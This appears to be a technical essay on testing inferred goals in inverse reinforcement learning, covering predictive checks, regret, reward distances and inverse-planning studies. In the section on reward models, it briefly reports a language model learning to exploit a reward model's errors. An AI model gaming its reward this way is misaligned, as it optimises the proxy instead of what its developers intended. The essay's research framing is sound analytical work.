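
The choice of feature largely determines what the check can find.

| Feature | What could make the real value extreme |
|---|---|
| Detours from the best route | The agent also values something off the route |
| Time to reach the goal | The agent does something else first, or gets stuck |
| Revisits to the same square | The agent repeats one mistake, where a Boltzmann policy errs at random |
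| Steps taken to find a way round a blocked path | The agent follows a fixed route, or doesn't know about the block |
| Repeats of the last choice made in the same situation | The agent has habits, or is still learning |

*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* recommends defining such measures without reference to any model, so that the tester can compute them in the same way from real and simulated behavior. *Model Criticism for Bayesian Causal Inference* (2016) distinguishes targeted measures, which summarize one aspect of the data, from omnibus measures of overall fit. Targeted measures are usually more useful for testing an inferred goal because a failure suggests where the problem is. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) gives the maximum and the autocorrelation as examples. For an agent in a maze, these could be the length of the longest trajectory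 and the correlation between successive turns.

Statistics that depend on the order of choices can reveal errors that don't show up in averages. The model that best fit GPT-5 in the inspection game reproduced its rate of working (32% simulated, 34% real) and its average payoff. But GPT-5 switched between working and shirking in 53% of rounds, compared with 43% in the simulations.

With enough data, even a trivial difference produces an extreme p-value. Sohail and colleagues therefore tested whether the difference was small enough to ignore, counting a feature as reproduced if more than 97.5% of the simulated values fell within 0.05 of the real one. For their human players, the best model reproduced all three features. The tester should also choose a few features in advance, because a correct model checked on 20 independent features at the 5% level would fail at least one 64% of the time.

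### A good score and a failed check

Suppose a mouse makes 20 held-out runs of ten steps each in a long corridor with cheese at one end. In the model, the mouse's goal is to reach the cheese. The posterior gives equal weight to three values of β, under which the mouse steps toward the cheese with probability 0.87, 0.90 or 0.93. These probabilities average 0.90, and the mouse steps toward the cheese 180 times out of 200. The average log score per step is −0.325, far better than the −0.693 of a coin toss, and no model that gives the same probability at every step could do better.

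The chosen feature is the number of runs without a wrong step. If each step is correct with probability 0.90, a ten-step run is perfect with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so about seven of the 20 runs should be perfect. Drawing the three values of β in turn widens the range, but about 98% of simulated records still have between two and 13 perfect runs. The real mouse made 18, and only about one simulated record in 25,000 has that many, so the model fails the check.

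All 20 wrong steps came from two runs, in which the mouse went steadily away from the cheese. Perhaps there was water at the other end and the mouse was thirsty on those days. The log score treated the wrong steps as 20 separate slips, occurring at the expected rate, but the mouse made only two decisions to go somewhere else. A behavioral clone given the previous steps as input would also have exposed the problem, because it could have learned that one wrong step is usually followed by another.

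### Why the check needs new data

The usual posterior predictive check fits the model to a record of behavior, simulates new records and compares them with the original, so it doesn't use held-out behavior. Sohail and colleagues also used the same data for fitting and checking. Fitting tends to pull simulated behavior toward the real behavior, which makes the failures in their checks more convincing but a pass less convincing.

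In the simplest case, the check cannot fail. Suppose a mouse went toward the cheese in 80% of trials, and the tester fits β to those trials and then checks how often simulated mice go toward the cheese. They will do so about 80% of the time, whatever the real mouse's goal was. MacDermott and colleagues showed that fitting β also matches the average utility achieved, so average utility is equally useless as a check on the data used for fitting.

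Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2023), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, work through a similar case. They fit a normal distribution with a known spread to data from a Cauchy distribution, which produces far more extreme values, and use the average as the feature. As the amount of data grows, the p-value approaches 0.5 whether or not the data are normal, because the fitted average follows the observed one. They show that two of the methods proposed for correcting such p-values afterwards also fail to detect the problem here. The ordinary check works better when the feature is unrelated to the fitted parameters, but it is often hard to know whether it is.

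Their remedy, the holdout predictive check, splits the data. The tester computes the posterior from one part, y_obs, and compares the simulations with the other, y_new. For a feature d, the p-value is

p = P( d(y_rep) ≥ d(y_new) | y_obs, y_new )

If the model is correct, p-values from repeated checks spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a 5% threshold wrongly rejects the model 5% of the time. Moran and colleagues prove this for features that are approximately normal in large samples. In the Cauchy example, the check rejects the wrong model with probability approaching 1.

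Three of their experiments compare the two kinds of check:

- They fitted a regression with 100 coefficients to 50 data points. When they let the coefficients vary almost freely, the model fitted the noise. The holdout check rejected it, while the ordinary check and both corrected versions did not.
- They fitted topic models, which describe each document as a mixture of themes, to 100,000 *New York Times* articles. The holdout check began to reject the models beyond 200 topics, as they started to memorize the data. The ordinary check never rejected any, even with 1,000 topics.
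- They fitted a model that assumes linear relationships to data with curved ones. The ordinary check rejected it 12.6% of the time, and the holdout check 63.2%.

Like a topic model with too many topics, a reward function with a separate number for every square can overfit, in this case by memorizing a route. However, the holdout check did not reject topic models with too few topics. Moran and colleagues suggest that an overly simple model can spread its predictions so widely that real data look typical. A goal model with a very low β could pass in the same way, because its simulated agents would vary enormously in how long they take to reach the goal. A pass is therefore weak evidence for a goal model unless its log score is also good.

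### Choosing the split

Li and Huggins (2022), in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, independently developed the same check and found that more data may not help it detect a model that gets a feature's average right but its variability wrong. In one of their simulations, the check detected a wrong model about 90% of the time, regardless of the amount of data. When the model overstates the variability, the check may almost never detect the error.

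Li and Huggins propose a "divided" check that splits the data into groups, runs a separate check on each, and tests whether the resulting p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They tried it on delays to flights leaving New York in 2013, using a model that failed to capture the longest delays. When the checks used a feature based on the average delay, the ordinary check never detected the failure and the single-split check detected it about half the time. The divided check soon detected it every time as the sample grew. But on 66 historical measurements of the speed of light, the divided check missed a misfit that both other checks found.

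The suggested number of groups for N independent observations is slightly less than √N. A tester with 100 trajectories would have about nine groups of 11 and would have to fit a reward to half of each group. A single split is therefore usually the practical choice for a person or an animal, while software agents can often supply enough runs for the divided check.

The result also depends on which data the tester holds out. Li and Huggins fitted a more detailed model to the flight delays and got a p-value of 0.63 when they held out stretches throughout the year, but 0.000 when they held out the end of the series. The model described the period it was fitted to but did not predict what followed. A claim about an agent's future behavior therefore has to be tested on data from after the fitted period. When the data cover several people, the split also has to match the claim. Holding out some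 of each person's trajectories checks the model of that person, while holding out whole people checks assumptions about how people differ.

Small samples can also make the check unreliable, because they give the prior more weight in the posterior. In Li and Huggins's simulations with an off-target prior, the single check rejected correct models too often once the prior carried a tenth or more of that weight. In Bayesian IRL from a handful of demonstrations, the prior could easily carry more. A tester can repeat the check under a different reasonable prior to see whether the result changes.

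### Cross-validation, WAIC and marginal likelihood

Three other Bayesian tools compare models by how well they predict, without setting aside one fixed test set.

| Method | What it estimates | How sequential behavior can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | The log score on new data of the same kind | Neighboring steps give away the one left out |
| WAIC | The same, from a single fit to all the data | It treats dependent steps as separate data points |
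| Marginal likelihood | The probability of the whole record before fitting | It counts dependent steps as independent evidence |

Cross-validation fits the model to part of the data, scores it on the rest, and repeats this until every part has been used for scoring. For behavior, each part should contain whole trajectories. Gelman, Hwang and Vehtari (2013), in *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models*, mention a variant for time series that leaves out a block of data instead of a single point. But even well-designed cross-validation gives little evidence of how well the model predicts behavior under new layouts or rules if the data contain none.

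The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) avoids repeated fitting. It starts with the log score on the training data and subtracts a penalty. *Bayesian model selection in the M-open setting* (2020) gives it as

WAIC = (1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | data) − V/n

V is the sum, over all n data points, of the variance of each point's log probability across the posterior. The penalty is therefore largest where the plausible rewards disagree. For example, the cheese reward might give a decision in the training data a probability of 0.9 and the crumb reward 0.1, with posterior probabilities of 70% and 30% for the two rewards. The decision's average probability is then 0.66, which has a logarithm of −0.42. The variance is 0.7 × 0.3 × (ln 0.9 − ln 0.1)², or 1.01, so the decision contributes −0.42 − 1.01 = −1.43. If we remove the decision and recompute the posterior, the decision's log probability is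 −1.33, so the penalty is about right.

*Comparison of Bayesian predictive methods for model selection* (2015) explains that WAIC and leave-one-out cross-validation agree when there is enough data. They can therefore make the same mistake. Both treat steps one at a time, so neither accounts for dependence between neighboring steps. Gelman and colleagues knew of no version of such criteria for dependent time series that was comparable to the block method.

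The marginal likelihood is the denominator in Bayes' rule:

p(data) = Σ_R p(R) p(data | R)

The marginal likelihood measures how well a family of rewards, with its prior, predicted the agent's recorded behavior before any fitting. The ratio of two marginal likelihoods is called a Bayes factor. *Agents and Devices* used this kind of comparison to decide whether a triangle was pursuing a balloon.

The marginal likelihood averages over the prior, so it can penalize a family of rewards that predicts well once fitted. Suppose a family contains 100 equally probable goals, one of them correct. The family's total log probability can be up to ln 100, or about 4.6, lower than that of the correct goal alone. If the correct goal predicts better than a rival by 0.05 in log probability per decision, the family could need about 92 decisions to make up that difference. Until then, the Bayes factor may favor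 the rival even if the fitted family already predicts better. A tester who cares about prediction after fitting can use the posterior from the training data as the prior for the held-out data.

Dependence between steps is a more serious problem, because ignoring it can greatly overstate the odds. If the steps are treated as independent, a difference of 20 in log marginal likelihood gives odds of nearly 500 million to one. We can roughly correct for dependence by dividing that difference by 10.5, the factor from the earlier example of 100 trajectories with correlated steps. The odds then fall to about seven to one.

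None of the three methods can show that the best candidate is adequate. For this reason, *Designing optimal behavioral experiments using machine learning* describes model comparison and simulation as complementary. Comparison finds the best available model, and simulation can show that even that model fails to produce the behavior in question.

### Finding the cause of a failure

Suppose someone closes the door on a mouse's usual route to the cheese. The simulated mice find another way within about five steps, but the real mouse stays at the door for 40. The p-value for this mismatch is the same whichever part of the model is wrong. The mouse may like that spot for its own sake, in which case the inferred reward is wrong. It may follow a habit and not search for alternatives, in which case the planner is wrong. Or it may expect the door to open again, in which case the model is wrong about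 the mouse's beliefs.

Further experiments can help separate these explanations. If the tester moves the cheese so that the route no longer passes the door, a mouse that likes the spot should still visit it. A mouse that waits because it falsely believes the door will reopen should stop once it learns, over many trials, that the door never does. If the mouse still goes to the door but doesn't visit the spot when it starts from elsewhere in the maze, habit becomes the better explanation. The tester should write down what each explanation predicts before running these trials.

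A predictive check can fail because the model is unable to produce the data or because its posterior was calculated inaccurately, and *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the check can't distinguish the two. To test the calculation, the tester can simulate behavior from known rewards and see whether the method recovers them. *Prior-Posterior Derived-Predictive Consistency Checks* (Sennhenn-Reulen, 2025) describes a systematic version of this test, which draws parameters from the prior, generates data from them and compares the resulting posteriors with that prior.

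*Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) warns that an inaccurate posterior might also pass a predictive check perfectly if it has collapsed onto the single best estimate. In the cheese and crumbs example, such a posterior would give the cheese reward a probability of 100% instead of 70%. If the mouse did prefer cheese, the simulations would match its behavior, and the check would not show that the tester had been too certain.

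## Why a reward that trains well may not explain behavior

Most IRL papers judge an inferred reward by the retraining test, which measures how much true reward a new agent earns after training on the inferred one. The tester must know the true reward, either because the observed agent was a simulation or because the task has an official score.

The usual measure is regret, the amount of true reward that the new agent misses out on:

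regret = J(π*) − J(π̂)

J is the expected return under the true reward, π* is the best possible policy, and π̂ is the policy the new agent learned. The expected value difference is roughly the same gap between the two policies' returns, usually averaged over states, but its exact definition varies between papers.

Suppose the mouse in the four-square corridor values cheese at 2 and crumbs at 1, but IRL swaps the two values. A new agent trained on this reward goes left from both middle squares. Under the true values, it earns 1 instead of 1.8 from square 2, and 0.9 instead of 2 from square 3. The average regret is 0.95, which is half of what the best policy earns. Once the inferred reward is fixed, this calculation doesn't use the observed mouse's behavior.

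In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) criticize the retraining test even for judging whether a reward is good for training. The test takes a lot of computation, and a bad result may only mean that the training algorithm failed. A good result may hold only in the environment tested. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the inferred reward ranks A first, C second and B third. An agent trained on that reward still goes to A, so the reward passes the test. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, even though the user prefers B.

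### Good for training, bad for prediction

The short-sighted mouse from earlier values the cheese twice as much as the crumb, but it eats the crumb whenever it starts on square 2. An agent trained on the correct reward has zero regret, yet it matches only half of the mouse's moves because it goes right from both square 2 and square 3.

Pairing the correct reward with a one-step planner fixes this. However, many other rewards would pass the retraining test equally well, and some of them make the one-step planner fail. Potential-based shaping produces such rewards. It adds a bonus or penalty to each step, based on a function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to every state:

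R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state. Along any path, each step adds the discounted potential of the state it enters, and the following step subtracts the same amount. If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, the added terms sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's return from that start therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

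In the corridor, let Φ be 1.8 on square 2, 2 on square 3, and 0 once the mouse has eaten.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Square 2, left to the crumb | 1 | −0.8 |
| Square 2, right | 0 | 0 |
| Square 3, left | 0 | −0.38 |
| Square 3, right to the cheese | 2 | 0 |

A one-step planner (β = 5) gives the mouse's move to the crumb a probability of 0.993 with the original reward, but 0.018 with the shaped reward. The average log score for the mouse's two moves drops from −0.003 to −2.08, exactly the far-sighted planner's score. This particular Φ moves all the later consequences of each action into its immediate reward, so the one-step planner now does as well as the far-sighted one.

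The same property makes shaping useful for training, since the learner gets informative feedback at every step instead of having to reach the cheese first. Qiao and Beling (2012), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, may have seen this effect by accident. They compared three IRL methods in grid worlds where an agent walks to a goal square. Given the agent's complete policy, all three methods recovered rewards whose optimal policy matched the observed one. But on a 30-by-30 grid, reinforcement learning took 75.1 seconds to find that policy with the reward from an older linear method, and 35.1 seconds with the reward from their main method. They suggest that their methods "tend to shape reward", although they did not test this.

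Qiao and Beling say that one reason to infer rewards is to predict behavior in unseen settings. But they measure accuracy by how often a retrained apprentice reaches the teacher's goal in new grids. An apprentice that reached the goal would count as a success even if it took a completely different route from the teacher's.

### Which rewards are interchangeable

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, 2025) shows exactly which changes to a reward do not affect a given use of it. Besides shaping and multiplying by a positive number, Skalse considers redistribution, which changes how the reward depends on the next state without changing its average for each state and action. The first three rows of the table are Skalse's results, and the last follows from the corridor example.

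| Use of the reward | Changes that never matter |
|---|---|
| Finding the best policies | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state |
| Ranking all policies | Shaping, redistribution and positive scaling |
| Predicting a far-sighted Boltzmann agent with a known β | Shaping and redistribution |
| Predicting an agent that looks one step ahead | Redistribution, but not shaping in general |

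Predicting behavior is therefore more demanding than finding the best policy. Suppose the cheese is worth 2 under one reward and 1.2 under another, and the crumb is worth 1 under both. The best policy is to go right in either case, so agents trained on the two rewards behave identically. But a far-sighted Boltzmann planner with β = 5 predicts that the mouse goes right from square 2 with probability 0.98 under the first reward and 0.60 under the second. Changing β can't make the two rewards' predictions match, because the mouse should make more mistakes on square 3 than on square 2 if the cheese is worth 2, and fewer if it is worth 1.2. Held-out choices can therefore distinguish two rewards that a retraining test in this corridor cannot.

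The third row also assumes that the planner uses the right discount factor. If it uses 0.5 instead of 0.9, the original cheese reward makes the two directions equally attractive from square 2, so it predicts that the mouse goes right 50% of the time, while the shaped version predicts 98%. Skalse finds that even mild errors in the assumed discount factor or effects of actions can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

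Redistributing reward leaves behavior unchanged only while actions keep the same effects. On an icy floor, a step toward the cheese might succeed three times out of four. A reward of 2 for arriving is then worth 1.5 on average, so a reward of 1.5 for attempting the step, whether or not it succeeds, leads to the same behavior. If the step later succeeded only one time in four, the reward for arriving would be worth 0.5 on average, while the reward for attempting would still be worth 1.5.

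### Good for prediction, bad for training

Suppose a mouse always starts on square 5 of a seven-square corridor, where the only food is cheese on square 7. The mouse looks two steps ahead and always goes right. If the inferred reward has a separate number for each square, the data give no information about the values of squares 1 to 4, because the mouse never visits them. The fitting procedure might happen to assign 2 to the cheese and 10 to reaching square 1. Reaching either square ends the episode.

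With a two-step planner and β = 5, this reward gives each of the mouse's moves a probability above 0.999. A new agent that looks further ahead calculates a return of 1.8 for going right and 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 for going left, so it walks to the empty end of the corridor and earns none of the true reward.

A far-sighted planner would have revealed the mistake at once by predicting that the mouse would go to square 1. In this example, the reward predicts well but trains badly because the new learner looks further ahead than the planner used for prediction. A planner learned from data can cause the same problem, as it did in the maze study by Shah and colleagues.

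Gleave and colleagues found something similar with adversarial IRL, which trains a policy to imitate an expert alongside a reward that distinguishes the policy's behavior from the expert's. The task was to steer a point around a wall to a goal, where an agent trained on the true reward earned −5.19. In two versions of the method, the policies trained alongside the reward earned −5.43 and −5.05, but new agents trained from scratch on the finished rewards earned only −27.3 and −30.7. Gleave and colleagues conclude that the rewards were reasonable for the transitions the original policies made, but not for the different ones a new learner makes. This is indirect evidence about prediction, because an agent's return doesn't measure how accurately the reward predicts behavior.

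### A gridworld where the two measures disagree

Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) report both kinds of measure for the same methods in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*. Their model, PRISM, infers several reward functions and when the agent switches between them. They tested it on a simulated agent that heads for one corner of a 5-by-5 grid but may give up and head for the opposite corner. Each time the agent hits a barrier, a hidden frustration counter goes up by one, and the probability of switching goals rises by 15 percentage points, up to 90%. The counter resets after a switch.

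They fitted the methods to 1,024 trajectories with five-fold cross-validation. PRISM had the best held-out likelihood, closely followed by HIQL, which also infers two rewards but assumes that switching between them is memoryless. The other three methods fit a single reward to all the trajectories. The table gives the mean absolute value difference for each of the agent's two intentions (lower is better).

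| Method | Rewards | "Goal" | "Abandon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 2 | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| HIQL | 2 | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| Inverse action-value iteration | 1 | 2.06 | 6.74 |
| Maximum causal entropy | 1 | 5.32 | 6.67 |
| Maximum entropy | 1 | 6.61 | 6.76 |

The paper says PRISM has the lowest value difference under both intentions, but its table contradicts this. For the "goal" intention, inverse action-value iteration, a single-reward method, has a lower value difference than PRISM (2.06 against 2.40). It is also lower when the comparison is limited to the starting state (1.41 against 1.74). PRISM's result varied by about 0.37 across the five folds, roughly the size of the difference between the methods, so the single-reward method may not be reliably better, but the table doesn't support the claim that PRISM is better.

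This is probably because the single reward mostly describes the trip to the goal. That would make it good for training an agent to make that trip but poor for the trip back, where PRISM is clearly ahead. Predicting when the agent gives up also raises PRISM's likelihood score. The value difference is calculated separately for each intention, so it doesn't measure this, although anyone trying to predict the agent would want to know when it gives up.

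### Distances between reward functions

Researchers have also tried to compare an inferred reward with the true one directly, without training anything. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that multiplying a reward by a large number changes it a lot numerically but leaves its ranking of policies the same, while a tiny reward is numerically close to its negative, which ranks policies in the opposite order.

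Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which has two steps. The first removes any shaping by converting each reward to a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for randomly drawn states and actions, and E averages over them. If someone adds a potential to the reward, the average changes by exactly the opposite amount, so C(R) stays the same. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two standardized rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and converts it to a distance:

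EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The EPIC distance between two rewards is 0 if they differ only by shaping and positive scaling, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated, and 1 if they are opposites. It can reveal differences that retraining misses. For example, Gleave and colleagues describe two rewards for a small grid with a cliff that have the same best policy when every move succeeds, but lead to different policies if the agent sometimes slips. The EPIC distance between these rewards is 0.27.

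In the task with the wall, the distances also predicted how well new agents would do. When the distances were measured on a mixture of expert and random behavior, the reward learned from reward labels was 0.03 from the true reward, and the one learned from preferences was 0.06 away. Agents trained on these two rewards did nearly as well as agents trained on the true one. The two adversarial rewards were 0.40 and 0.89 from the true reward.

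The measured distance between two rewards depends on the transitions used to compare them. Gleave and colleagues showed this with a reward they designed to make such methods fail. It matches the true reward everywhere except near a "mirage" on the far side of the wall, which gives more reward than the goal does. On the expert's transitions, its distance from the true reward was 0.00005, because the expert almost never goes near the mirage. On the mixture, the distance was 0.40, and agents trained on this reward scored −30.4.

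*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) identifies another weakness in EPIC, which is that its random draws evaluate learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate. The paper proposes an alternative, DARD, that takes account of how the environment works. *STARC* removes redistribution as well as shaping, then divides each reward by its size and measures the distance between the results. This distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

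Skalse and colleagues also prove that the STARC distance sets an upper and a lower limit on worst-case regret. This regret is the most true reward an agent could lose by switching from any policy to another that the inferred reward rates at least as highly, measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies. EPIC provides neither limit under this definition. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.856 for one version of STARC, 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD. Distance estimates are rougher in continuous environments. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance between a reward and its shaped version was 0.90 when it should have been 0, compared with 1.71 for a reward and its opposite.

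All of these methods need a second reward to compare with the inferred one. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) calls this direct reward comparison. In a simulation, the second reward can be the true one, but the true reward of a real mouse or person is unknown. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing the rewards that different methods infer and trusting the larger clusters. Such agreement is weak evidence if the methods share an assumption about the planner, since they may all make the same mistake.

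A tester can still use these distances to plan a prediction test. If two candidate rewards have a STARC distance of zero in some environment, they lead to the same predictions there under any far-sighted Boltzmann planner, provided β is fitted separately for each reward. To tell them apart, the tester needs a different environment or a good reason to use another kind of planner.

### Accurate reward models can be poor teachers

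Language model training is a large-scale example of the difference between an accurate reward and a useful one. Developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. They usually judge the reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Like top-1 accuracy, this share doesn't reflect how far apart the scores are.

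Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show why that matters. Suppose a language model nearly always gives one of two answers, and the reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.50. All other answers get −1. The ranking may be perfect, but the language model gets almost no signal about which of its usual answers is better. Razin and colleagues measure this signal by the reward variance, which is how much the scores vary across the answers the language model is likely to give. They prove that the minimum time needed to gain a given amount of reward grows as the variance shrinks, in proportion to

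variance^(−1/3)

A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises this minimum tenfold. In a simplified setting, a perfectly accurate reward model can provably be arbitrarily slower to train with than one that gets nearly every pair wrong.

Razin and colleagues then trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several reward models, using another, high-quality reward model as the "true" reward. One reward model ranked every pair of answers correctly, but they had moved its scores closer together, giving it a variance of 0.11. The others ranked 59–66% of pairs correctly on the language model's own answers, with variances of 0.31 to 0.63. Training on the perfectly accurate model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one imperfect reward model worked better than training on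 the true reward.

That advantage was temporary. With longer training on an imperfect reward model, the true reward levels off sooner and may start to fall, because the language model learns to exploit the reward model's errors. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own answers, 0.83 with variance, and 0.94 with a combination of the two. These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of them built to be accurate but uninformative, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy generally hurts.

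The best reward model also depended on which language model was learning from it. Answers that are common for one language model may be very rare for another, so the same scores can give one a strong training signal and the other almost none. A retraining result therefore depends on both the reward and the learner, much as a prediction score depends on both the reward and the planner.

### Choosing a test

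Like Arora and Doshi, Skalse distinguishes between uses of IRL. IRL has to infer the agent's real preferences if the aim is to understand its motives, but not if the aim is only to imitate it.

| Purpose | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Training a new agent to do a task | Regret, using the intended training algorithm and environments |
| Predicting a particular agent | Log score on held-out behavior, with a stated planner |
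| Checking an IRL method | Distance from the known rewards of simulated agents, and log score in new layouts |
| Choosing a reward model for a language model | Trial training runs on that language model, long enough to expose errors it can exploit |

Researchers who claim that an animal, a person or a network pursues some goal should report how well that goal predicts its behavior in new situations, even if a new agent trained on the inferred reward performs very well. They can also report the retraining result, but the new agent's regret would be just as low if the observed agent had behaved quite differently and led to the same inferred reward.

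Some applications need both tests. A robot assistant might infer what someone wants from their behavior and then help them get it. It has to predict the person well enough to infer the right goal, and the reward it infers also has to be correct in situations the person never enters. With the reward from the seven-square corridor, such a robot could predict nearly every move the mouse makes and still carry the mouse to the end of the corridor that has no cheese.

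## What inverse-planning studies of people measure

Like the robot assistant, people often have to work out what someone wants from a few actions. Cognitive scientists model this ability as inverse planning. The observer uses a rough model of how agents choose actions to work backwards from an action to the goals and beliefs that would explain it. These models use the same mathematics as Bayesian IRL, usually with a Boltzmann planner.

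The same model can be tested against what observers conclude about an actor or against what the actor does next. If everyone who watches a mouse thinks it wants cheese, a model that outputs "cheese" matches the observers perfectly, even if the mouse is looking for water.

### Guessing an alien's goal

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed 16 people animations of a dot moving around a 17-by-9 grid. They told participants that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three goals, marked A, B and C. A wall, sometimes with a gap, stood in its way. Each of the 99 animations paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

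In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people watched an alien reach its goal up to four times, then rated which of two paths it was more likely to take from a new starting point. Some aliens had passed through the same out-of-the-way square each time, which suggested a subgoal there.

Baker and colleagues compared people's average ratings with the output of four models. All four use a Boltzmann planner that penalizes every step until the alien reaches its goal. The table gives the cross-validated correlation for each model.

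| What the model assumes | Current goal | Earlier goal | Future path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that may change at any step | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal, perhaps with a subgoal on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Only the latest move matters | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

No model did best in all three experiments. The model with a changing goal matched people's judgments about goals but did poorly on future paths, because it treated a detour as a change of goal, which gives no reason to expect the same detour next time.

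The last model is a heuristic that ignores everything before the latest move, yet it did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment. In most of the animations, all four models gave similar answers. The main exceptions came after the alien had passed a wall with a gap in it. If it had gone round the wall instead of through the gap, participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the latest moves fitted both equally well, while the heuristic gave A and B nearly equal probabilities. As with held-out behavior, a few well-chosen cases accounted for most of the difference between the models.

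### Agreement is not accuracy

Baker and colleagues generated each path by choosing the alien's goal, and then whether it went round the wall or through the gap. In one animation the alien was heading for B but went the long way round. During the detour, participants thought B unlikely, and the changing-goal model also gave it a low probability. When the alien turned toward B, participants quickly switched to B. The model's inference switched too, accounting for the turn as a change of goal.

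By the experimenters' own design, however, the goal had been B throughout. The participants' judgments were reasonable, since an alien heading for B should have used the gap. But the model earned part of its 0.97 by agreeing with people at moments when both favored the wrong goal. (One could also argue that a dot has no goal to be wrong about, in which case accuracy isn't even defined here.)

The fitted parameters also describe the observers. In the first experiment, the changing-goal model matched people best with β = 2.0 and a 25% chance of a new goal after each step. In the second, the best values were β = 0.5 and 65%, although the aliens' paths came from the same set. Baker and colleagues suggest that participants assumed a noisier alien the second time, perhaps because the instructions said that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decide where to go. They also suggest that judging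 an earlier goal was harder. Neither explanation involves how the aliens moved. A tester who used β from such a study to predict an actor would be relying on other people's opinion of how reliable that actor is.

Correlation can also be high when a model's probabilities differ from people's. Suppose people put the chance of goal A at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 in three animations, while a model puts it at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The correlation is 1, although the model is far less confident than the people. The log score would penalize the model for this if people's confidence was justified. Because the correlations use average ratings, a model can match the group well without matching any one participant.

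### Adding beliefs

The aliens in these models know everything about their surroundings. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach to actors who can be mistaken. In one scenario, a student leaves the office, sees a Korean food truck, and walks past it to look behind a building. The student finds a Lebanese truck there and comes back to the Korean one. People infer that the student likes the Mexican truck best, though it isn't there, and had expected to find it behind the building.

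The first experiment asked 16 people to rate the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 animated scenarios of this kind. In the second, 176 people saw a path and knew which food the actor preferred, but had to infer where three food carts were. The full model infers beliefs, desires and what the actor has seen, all at once. Two of the alternatives each remove one part of it, and the third uses only cues from the actor's movements. These are the cross-validated correlations with people's average ratings:

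| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| The actor always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing the penalty for walking from the model ruined its inferences about beliefs, because a detour reveals what someone expects to find only if they avoid unnecessary walking. Movement cues predicted people's belief ratings about as well as the full model did, but mostly by sorting the scenarios into two clusters, with little variation within each.

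The full model's 0.91 correlation with people's desire ratings also came mostly from differences between types of scenario. There were seven types, such as "checks behind the building and comes back". Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios had almost no correlation with the ratings (0.07), partly because the ratings hardly varied within a type.

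The researchers generated 78 scenarios and left out five that didn't fit the assumption that the actor is rational. Leaving them out is reasonable in a study of how people interpret rational action, but it would be a serious error in a test of an actor's goal, because the behavior that doesn't fit is the evidence against the goal.

Baker and colleagues point out that people may assume others act rationally in situations where they don't. In those situations, a planner that assumes rationality would correctly model the observer but not the actor. They expect the assumption to match actual behavior better when people walk to food, an ancient problem that people may well solve efficiently.

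Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017) measured observers' choices instead of their ratings in *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*. Their 43 participants watched two agents choose between slot machines that paid out in food. The participants knew which foods each agent liked but never saw what the machines delivered. Then they chose machines for themselves. A model that infers what the machines contain explained their choices better than one that copies the agent's choices, or reverses those choices when the agent's tastes are the opposite of the participant's. The difference was clearest for the middle-ranked machine, where reversing a preference gives little guidance.

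This is good evidence that people do more than imitate. But the participants already knew the agents' preferences, so they were inferring facts about the machines. The model was meant to explain the participants' own choices.

### Predicting drivers and walkers

Other researchers have fitted rewards to people's behavior to predict more of it. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues trained a model on the route preferences of 25 taxi drivers, using over 100,000 miles of driving. The model lets the value of a road depend on context and is meant to generalize to situations that aren't in the data.

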